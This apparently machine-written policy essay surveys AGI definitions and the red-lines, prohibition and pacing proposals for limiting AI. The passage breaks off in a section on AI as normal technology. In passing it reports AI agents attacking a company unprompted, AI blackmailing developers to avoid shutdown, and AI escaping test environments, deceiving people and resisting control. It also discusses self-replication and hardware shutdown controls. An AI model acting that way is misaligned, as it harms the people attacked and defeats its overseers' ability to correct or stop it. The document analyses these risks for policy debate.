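# How the prospect of artificial general intelligence bears on the limits governments should set for AI

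## What AGI is, what limits on AI are, and how the argument runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in an article about military technology, but few people noticed. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, the researcher Shane Legg suggested it as a book title a few years later. "Artificial intelligence" could then mean a chess program or a spam filter, and his colleagues wanted a name for the field's original ambition. Some of the world's largest companies now pursue AGI openly. Many scientists, campaigners and heads of government think that AI may soon surpass human intelligence and that states must therefore decide now what AI systems may not be or do. Others reply that AGI is too distant, too vague or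 too speculative to base law on, or that early limits would do more harm than good.

This dispute is partly about evidence and partly about vocabulary. People who argue about AGI often have different machines in mind, and those who call for limits often want different rules.

### Three definitions of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold (2023). The scale grades AI systems on generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, meaning how well it does them compared with people. A general system is "Emerging" AGI (Level 1) if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. It is "Competent" (Level 2) if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" (Level 3) at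 the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" (Level 4) at the 99th and "Superhuman" (Level 5) if it outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill a task requires, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.

On this scale, ChatGPT was already an Emerging AGI in September 2023. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI, which no public system had then reached, came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI". They offered no test, and left it to later work to decide which tasks belong in the set and what share of them a system must pass.

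*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It tests for this using ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence that underlies most modern clinical intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes 10 per cent to the total score, and a system must score 100 per cent to count as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete or recalling the gist of a story.

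GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain newly learned information. Because all the abilities are weighted equally, a system that lacks this one cannot score above 90 per cent.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) advocates that governments keep companies from building AGI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and he defines AGI by the combination of properties he considers dangerous. The essay's executive summary places AGI at the intersection of three properties, each present to a high degree: autonomy (the capacity to act independently), generality (the range of work a system can take on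 and adapt to) and intelligence (skill at mental work). A system that is capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous only within a small domain is not AGI in his full sense. Full AGI has all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

Aguirre concedes that this is a very high bar. No individual meets it, and in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* he compares it to the ability a large group of top experts would have if merged. He therefore adds lesser grades. "Weak" AGI performs tasks at an average human level, and "partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy.

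So the human standard ranges from the median skilled adult, through one well-educated adult, to the best experts in every field at once. The definitions differ more deeply on autonomy. Morris and colleagues rated it separately, on six levels from no AI to a fully autonomous agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little supervision). They argue that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but people choose how much to grant, so a company could build an AGI and use it only to answer questions. The test used by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves autonomy out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, criticizes the test for not stating whether good answers to prompts are enough. Aguirre treats autonomy as a necessary part of AGI. A government that adopted Morris and colleagues' definition could allow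 AGI and regulate how much autonomy people give it. It could not do this under Aguirre's definition, because a system without autonomy would not count as AGI.

The graded and test-based approaches have since become more similar. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google's follow-up to the levels, classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### One model, several verdicts

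OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, setting off a public argument about whether AGI had arrived. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At the September launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived but gave no definition, as Expansión noted in *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, answered that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions.

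Astra counts as an AGI on the graded scale, but its level is uncertain. It easily meets Level 1. According to OpenAI figures reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. With a near-perfect score on a set of very hard mathematics problems, there is a reasonable case for Level 2. The results don't settle the question, because the percentage of tasks Astra completed doesn't show how it compares with the median skilled adult, and Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks to use.

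Astra is probably not an AGI under the test-based definition. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this is an inference, but a single gap is enough to fail a test with a pass mark of 100 per cent. Huxiu reports that in unfamiliar environments Astra creates its own notation to keep track of what it finds, then discards it, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next. This looks like the same gap in long-term memory storage for which GPT-5 scored zero.

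Aguirre's categories give a third answer, that Astra fits "partial" AGI better than "full". Full AGI would do roughly all intellectual work at or beyond expert level without help. Astra is broad and in places better than experts, but it leaves more than half of the workflow automation test undone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues matched to their Level 4.

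A model's score on a test can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into game-like environments without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard reports that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that let it keep its own reasoning between moves. Anyone who applies a definition of AGI must therefore decide whether to judge the model alone or together with the software around it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that neither result was proof of AGI.

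If one party measures AI against the median skilled adult and another against the combined abilities of the world's best experts, a very wide range of systems will count as AGI for the first and not for the second. Huxiu concludes that so much disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, since its arrival would end the disagreement, but that does not follow while people use such different standards.

### AGI and superintelligence

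Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Great ability at one task is not enough. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists, and Morris and colleagues classed it as superhuman but narrow. They reserved "superintelligence" for a general system at Level 5, which outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks.

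Other writers set a higher threshold. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, distinguishes "superhuman" AI, which might be only mildly smarter than the most competent people, from "superintelligent" AI, which no individual or organised group could compete with in any domain of practical importance. Aguirre also compares superintelligence with collective human expertise. At a minimum, he pictures many AGIs, each more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating closely.

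The boundary between AGI and superintelligence therefore depends on who is defining the terms, and Aguirre's full AGI is close to what Morris and colleagues would call superintelligence. Most warnings link the two concepts through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Aguirre expects this process to run away once AI systems are as good at AI research as the people who now do it. For anyone who shares that expectation, AGI is the last convenient point at which to stop, even if they fear superintelligence rather than AGI itself.

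### Four kinds of limit

A limit on AI is a rule about how people may build or use AI, or about how AI systems may behave. Breaching a limit either is an offence or triggers a duty, such as adding safeguards. A red line is a limit that no one may cross under any circumstances. A threshold is a measured value, such as a test score or the amount of computing power used to train a model, at which a limit or duty starts to apply. Limits fall into four kinds, depending on what the rule applies to.

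A limit on uses restricts what people may do with an AI system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, gives the example of a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems. The same software may be lawful in another setting.

A limit on behaviours concerns what a system does, whatever its user has asked for. One such limit in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI, is that AI systems must not break into other computer systems. An agent that spied through someone's webcam would also be in breach, even if the spying helped with a legitimate request. *AI red lines* says governments would enforce limits on uses mainly through penalties after the event, but for behaviours they could also set design requirements that developers must meet beforehand.

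A limit on capabilities applies to what a system could do, even if it never does it. OpenAI has adopted such a limit for itself, and a law could take the same form. The company's safety framework requires it to "halt further development" if a model passes a critical level of skill at cyberattack, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a matching standard.

A limit on development applies while a system is being built, before anyone knows what it can do. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, backed by legal requirements and by security features built into the chips.

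All four kinds of limit can apply to the same hazard. To prevent an AI system from copying itself onto other machines, for example, a government could forbid people to deploy AI for that purpose, or require that no system do it. It could also bar the release of any system that has shown the ability in tests, or cap computing power at a level where it expects the ability not to appear. An inspector would check for a person's act in the first case, a system's act in the second, a test result in the third and a quantity of computation in the fourth. Limits that apply earlier in a system's life rely less on someone noticing a breach in time, but they are likely to stop more harmless work.

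Published lists tend to mix limits on behaviours with limits on capabilities. The *Global Call* includes among its "behaviours" a ban on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without human authorisation, which is a limit on capabilities. Under the World Economic Forum version, systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. A system that could replicate but never did would break only the first rule.

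Some limits don't need a definition of AGI. A ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions would have the same wording whether AGI is two years away or impossible. But Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent AGI, so any doubt about what AGI is makes it unclear where to set them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for defining limits now, which appeals such as the *Global Call* compress into a few paragraphs, rests on five premises.

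1. **AGI could arrive within the time governments need to make rules.** This compares two durations, so AGI need not be close in absolute terms. It need only be closer than an effective law or treaty.
2. **AGI could cause irreversible harm, including loss of control.** Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system.
3. **Waiting for proof risks acting too late.** If the harm is irreversible, the event that proves the danger may also remove the chance to respond.
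4. **Governments can state useful limits now.** The limits must be precise enough to tell a breach from compliance, and they must bear on systems that do not yet exist.
5. **Governments can make those limits hold.** Rival companies and rival states must keep to them, which calls for verification, the means by which outsiders check that a limit is being kept.

The conclusion is that defining limits is urgent. The first three premises are reasons to hurry, and the last two are reasons to think hurrying would achieve something. Someone could fully accept the danger and still reject the conclusion because they think nobody can yet write a workable limit or enforce one.

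Premises 1 and 2 are only claims about what *could* happen. To rebut them, an opponent has to show that AGI's early arrival, or irreversible harm from it, is unlikely enough to disregard, not just that AGI may take decades or may turn out harmless.

The word "AGI" must also mean the same thing in both premises. Morris and colleagues associated Expert AGI with job losses and economic disruption, and thought that most concerns about existential risk would emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. A forecast that Competent AGI is near therefore does not establish that the machine in premise 2 is near. The argument needs either a forecast for the higher levels or a reason to think they would follow quickly.

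People who want limits before AGI exists accept all five premises. Those who think AGI is the wrong basis for limits reject premises 1 and 4 because they consider AGI too distant to be urgent and too vague to write into law. Many of them also regard the harms in premise 2 as speculative. Those who expect early limits to do more harm than good can accept the first two premises, but they reject premise 3, because they think acting too soon also causes harm, and they reject premise 5.

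## The case for setting limits before AGI exists

People who accept all five premises still disagree about which limit follows from them. Some want red lines, which are uses, acts and abilities that governments would put off limits for any AI system. Others want prohibition, a ban on building superintelligence. A third group, which includes many employees of the AI companies, wants pacing, which means slowing development down. By late 2026 the argument between these groups had come to centre on recursive self-improvement.

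### Red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five things no AI system should do or be able to do. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part. They should not act to gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They should also not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four lines. This last limit protects the rest, because a safety test is worthless if the system can fake the result.

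The scientists paired the list with duties for governments and developers. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they know what companies in their territory are building. Developers would have to show, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will stay within the lines. The scientists wanted the tests ready before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing a line. Because they expected the risks to grow as AI approached human intelligence, this meant acting before AGI.

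The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* turned this scientists' list into a diplomatic demand. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational and robustly enforced by then. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that meaningful control will become harder to keep in the coming years. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Gary Marcus, who thinks today's systems fall short of AGI.

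The organisers give examples of limits without endorsing any particular one. Besides the nuclear launch ban, the examples of prohibited uses include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, AI that poses as human, child sexual abuse material, and the manipulation of whole populations by systems more persuasive than human experts. The examples of prohibited behaviours are the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and unauthorised self-replication or significant self-improvement. The organisers also list a "termination principle", which would ban developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

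The coalition for setting limits now is wide because most of the uses cited as examples don't depend on AGI, and some of its members leave AGI out of their argument. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former heads of government and leading scientists, bases its call for urgent action on weapons, surveillance and the electricity and water that data centres consume, and doesn't mention AGI.

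The *Global Call* justifies its choice of 2026 by arguing that the room for effective intervention is shrinking while harm across borders becomes more likely. It cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted control, and the companies' own ratings of their newest models as a medium to high risk for biological misuse. It also cites a forecast, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, of when AI systems could replicate and spread across the internet by themselves. The earliest date was late 2025 and the median was 2027. Only this forecast points to a particular year, and it concerns only one of the lines, while the other evidence supports acting soon in general.

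The text calls for enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but by then the organisers' own plan would have produced only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Even if governments had followed the plan on time, enforcement would probably have come after the median date in the forecast.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand on 7 September 2026, addressing it to the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He offered a standard that needs no definition of AGI. He described AI that breaks out of its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful". Anyone can understand this standard, but it identifies a dangerous system only after the system has misbehaved, whereas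 the Beijing scientists wanted proof beforehand.

Later that month, the groups behind the *Global Call* narrowed their demand. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, they and other organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, gave a technical reason for the limit at a conference reported in El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* (2026). She said that as AI takes over more of AI development, it becomes very hard to ensure that the new system is being trained towards the objective people intended.

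The signatories noted that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits on AI self-improvement. They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent bodies verify. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only in-house. Covering in-house systems matters because a company can use an unreleased model to help develop its successor. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis. The signatories welcomed a call that week by more than 27 heads of state and government for AI to remain under human control. Three months before the *Global Call*'s deadline, the signatories were still asking governments to open negotiations.

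Red lines are a stricter policy than they first appear because developers must prove that their systems will respect them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares this duty to nuclear safety regulation, under which an operator must prove that failure is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor. It argues that the developers of today's language models probably could not provide such proof, because the models are too opaque and people keep finding prompts that defeat their safeguards. A developer who can't provide the proof has to redesign the system. Applied literally, a behavioural red line would therefore keep many present systems off the market, and its supporters would be defending something close to a ban.

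### Prohibition

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the non-profit ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion for an outright ban. He says the leading companies are trying to build fully autonomous systems vastly more capable than people without understanding the ones they have. Engineers grow these systems from enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and the result is opaque even to them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Developers can test what a system does and add guardrails, but they can't inspect why it does it.

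In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that greater intelligence would make loopholes in an AI system's rules a worse problem. In his example, people give a system a goal and describe in ordinary language what it must not do. These rules are bound to be incomplete, as laws and contracts are. If the system can easily reach the goal under every interpretation of the rules, all goes well. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. Corporate lawyers already do this with laws, and legislators close the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to fix the rules for a system cleverer than the best legal team.

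Bengio concludes that governments should regulate AI and fund much more safety research. Miotti and Aguirre go further, as do Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If no list of forbidden behaviours can constrain a system smarter than its overseers, the only limit that works is to stop anyone from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence includes domains in which nobody could compete with it, and supervision is presumably one of them, so much of the conclusion follows from the definition. The definition doesn't show that the system would want to escape supervision. That part of the argument depends on reasoning like Bengio's.

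Miotti also argues that even if one scientist discovered how to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building it without that method. This is a good reason for governments to step in, but a law requiring everyone to use the method would address the problem as well as a ban would. His main argument shows that nobody can currently demonstrate control over such a system, but not that control is impossible. His statement that no technical solution is in sight is a judgement about current research, and it supports a ban for as long as it remains true.

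Chapter 8 of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes how a ban could work. Aguirre separates what governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they must manage, the powerful general systems that already exist. He wants the definitions for the prohibitions to be as crisp as possible, so he proposes caps on computing power. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the specialised chips used for AI are expensive, scarce and very hard to make, and an auditor can count the calculations they perform.

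Much of the checking would happen inside the chips. Phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software and makes a stolen phone useless, and Aguirre would build similar features into AI chips. A chip could work differently, or not at all, depending on where it is. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also require a licence for each small amount of computation. The authority issuing the licences, which Aguirre calls the governor, could switch a model off by withholding the next one. Another control would limit how fast a model may run.

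Governments would use these tools to restrain companies, and would restrain one another by agreement, since a company can avoid a national ban by moving. Miotti adds that countries could be monitored from outside, using satellites to spot the data centres, which use as much power as small cities. The supply chain is also narrow, with almost all of the most advanced chips coming from TSMC in Taiwan, the machines that make them from ASML in the Netherlands, and the designs overwhelmingly from Nvidia. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

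Miotti's essay gives neither a figure for the cap nor a condition for lifting the ban. The signatories of the public appeal he cites, from the autumn of 2025, wanted a prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. They did not say who would decide whether those two conditions had been met.

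A ban enforced through hardware would become less effective over time. Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed for superintelligence, perhaps within a few years to a level that nobody can monitor. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable systems every year, and governments would have to keep lowering it, restricting more ordinary computing each time. On Miotti's account, such a ban would delay superintelligence, and what people do during the delay matters as much as the ban.

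### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They regard the first two as uncertain but still favour preparing, because some of the preparations would have little downside if the danger proved overblown.

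On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

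Dario Amodei rejected the calls for a pause in 2023 because he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the failures that researchers need to study, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The time would go to more careful operations, alignment (making systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026). This argument supports setting limits before AGI exists, but only once systems are advanced enough for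 researchers to learn from and before they are too dangerous to study.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can report on training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

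On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and adds that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

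The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly little. After the first essay, he compared Amodei to a motorist near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe course is to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changes the proposed speed from 50 to 85. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would then total 84 days. Six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the one to two years that Amodei says he needs. Even that overstates the gain, since people and older models could continue the research during each wait. By Amodei's own standard, only the legal requirement could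 provide enough time, and the voluntary waits would serve as a demonstration.

Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. His case depends mostly on that last belief, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he mostly asserts. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set an example.

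### Where the three versions part

| | Red lines | Prohibition | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Named uses, acts and abilities | Building superintelligence and, for Aguirre, full AGI | How fast capabilities grow |
| Who may go ahead | Developers who prove that their system stays within the lines | Nobody, for the forbidden systems | Developers who have taken enough time over safeguards, as outside evaluators confirm |
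| Recursive self-improvement | Limited by a common, independently verified threshold until it is safe | Stopped now, by law and for every company | Slowed by a wait before each new model may do AI research |
| What ends the limit | Nothing, for a true red line | Scientific consensus and public support, in the 2025 appeal | Each wait runs out |

The deepest disagreement is about whether people can learn to control a more powerful system by studying a weaker one. Amodei thinks they can if they get a little more time. Miotti thinks control research is falling so far behind that more time spent on the present kind of work would not be enough. Supporters of red lines don't have to take a side, because they leave the proof to developers. Their approach would lead to Amodei's result if developers could produce that proof and to Miotti's if they could not.

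The dispute about rival states follows from the dispute about whether anyone can control superintelligence. If nobody can, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and Miotti can say that no country has an interest in anyone building it, including itself. But if careful engineers can control it, building it first is worth a great deal, and Amodei has reason to worry about which country does.

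They also differ over who should decide when to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which leaves the judgement to a company that would lose a great deal by stopping. The signatories of the AI Safety Connect statement would give the decision to a public authority, and Aguirre would write it into law.

The camps overlap. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, signed the AI Safety Connect statement. In a September *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre welcomed pacing but insisted that the urgency required practical solutions. But in November he and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed a public condemnation of Anthropic, described in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute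 noted that, according to Anthropic's stock market flotation filing, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing over 90 per cent of its own code. Aguirre demanded that Anthropic stop its drive for self-improvement at once and push for a law that would also bind its competitors. He and Amodei describe the same danger in similar words, but Aguirre thinks it makes continuing wrong, while Amodei sees it as a reason to continue more slowly.

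### Bengio's replies to common objections

Bengio signed the *Global Call* and is among the most prominent scientists to argue for early limits. In his 2024 essay, he goes through the reasons people give for not worrying. He generally answers that because the stakes are so high, the burden of proof lies with those who see no danger.

Bengio answers people who say AI has no true intelligence or consciousness by arguing that only a system's abilities and goals matter. He tells those who think AGI is decades away that nobody can be sure of this, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. He admits that he and most other researchers had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. This is a good reason to start building institutions early. It gives less support to any particular rule, because the more uncertain the date and form of AGI, the more likely an early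 rule is to address the wrong problem. Bengio partly accepts this when he says that rigid regulation would work badly and recommends broad principles that a regulator can adapt.

Others accept the prospect of AGI but doubt that superintelligence would follow. Bengio answers that a system needs only to match the best people at AI research. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it continuously, which might lead from AGI to superintelligence in months. The case for early limits depends on this link between AGI and the systems people most fear. The link was a conjecture in 2024. Two years later Amodei described the first stage as under way, though AI that speeds up research under human direction is still a long way from the self-sustaining process Bengio had in mind.

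Bengio disagrees with people who expect a superintelligent system to be kind. He points out that a system with any goal of preserving itself would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and that someone could give it such a goal on purpose. He adds that peaceful bargains depend on neither side being confident that it could defeat the other.

Bengio answers the complaint that slowing down delays cures and growth by arguing that it is worth finding the cure for cancer a little later to avoid a risk of losing everything. How persuasive this is depends on the size of the risk and the length of the delay, and delay does real harm. Amodei, who also wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Bengio takes the size of the risk from a December 2023 survey, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing harm on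 the scale of extinction at 5 per cent. He also uses this figure to answer the charge of falling for Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite loss should govern our actions however small its probability, because 5 per cent is not tiny. He concedes that such figures are educated intuitions and can't be the only basis for policy.

Campaigners against AI's present harms have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because they say it takes attention from discrimination and surveillance. He answers that a democracy can discuss several things at once and that both groups want public oversight of AI. He signed The Elders' declaration alongside Kate Crawford, who studies the social and environmental costs of AI today, which is some evidence for his view.

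On China, he argues that a system beyond human control would threaten every country, so neither side wants the other to make a fatal mistake. But he fears that governments will keep racing because they will see an adversary's supremacy as a concrete danger and loss of control as a speculative one. He rejects the claim that it is too late for limits, because a limit that only lowers the chance of catastrophe is still worth having. He also objects to publishing the most advanced models for anyone to use, because nobody can recall a published model once a flaw is found. He argues that elected governments should decide when publication becomes too dangerous.

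### The analogy with nuclear and biological weapons

Bengio thinks a treaty can succeed if the parties share an interest in it and can check that the others comply. Supporters of red lines and of prohibition often point to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as proof that rivals can meet both conditions. How well those treaties have worked is a separate question from whether controlling AI is like controlling those weapons.

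Biological weapons are a better comparison than nuclear weapons for understanding states' shared interest in limiting AI. States want nuclear weapons because they can control them and gain power from them. Miotti claims that superintelligence would obey no owner. In this respect it would resemble a pathogen, and Bengio observes that armies have rarely used pathogens mainly because they can't be sure the weapon won't harm their own side. If AI is like this, states have more reason to renounce it than they ever had to renounce nuclear weapons. But everyone accepts that a virus can infect either side, while a government that trusts its engineers may expect advanced AI to obey. Systems just below the forbidden level would also be extremely useful, so even a state that wanted only those would have a reason to develop AI right up to the limit.

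The nuclear comparison is stronger at first when it comes to checking compliance. Aguirre likens large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and notes that chips have the added advantage that locks can be built into them. The comparison weakens over time because research keeps reducing the computation needed for a given level of AI, while physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. It weakens further once a model exists. Bengio warns that controls on chips are not enough if someone can steal the finished model, because running or adapting it costs little. A stolen model is more like a virus sample than a warhead, since the thief can make unlimited copies. Inspectors could therefore rely on nuclear-style checks only until training ends.

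The nuclear analogy helps least with timing, which distinguishes this case from ordinary regulation. Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after two of the weapons had destroyed cities. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated one in conflict since, but several states went on to build them, and his proposed ban is on building. The *Global Call* lists a closer precedent, the 2005 UN declaration against human cloning, which governments adopted before anyone was known to have cloned a person. This shows that states can object to a technology in advance, but they gave up very little because cloning promised them almost no power or money.

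## The case that AGI is the wrong basis for limits

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, do not expect AI to outgrow the institutions that deal with other technologies, whereas supporters of red lines, prohibition and pacing all do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in their sense can still transform daily life, as both of those did. They argue that the change will take decades, and that people and organisations will decide how it goes and can stay in charge of the machines.

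Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They leave military AI out of their analysis and expect AI to become far more advanced. If they are right, a government that builds its laws around the arrival of AGI is preparing for the wrong event. Other critics go further and object to the idea of AGI itself, or to the attention it takes from the harm that AI does today.

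### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion occurs as that use spreads through society. A better method has little effect on the economy until it has passed through the later stages.

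Self-driving cars show how slowly a method can become a product. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That took more than two decades because cars can't learn by crashing, whereas a program can safely lose any number of chess games. In other kinds of work, the obstacle is unwritten knowledge, which an AI system may have to learn separately in each organisation. Privacy rules can also stop organisations from sharing their data with each other.

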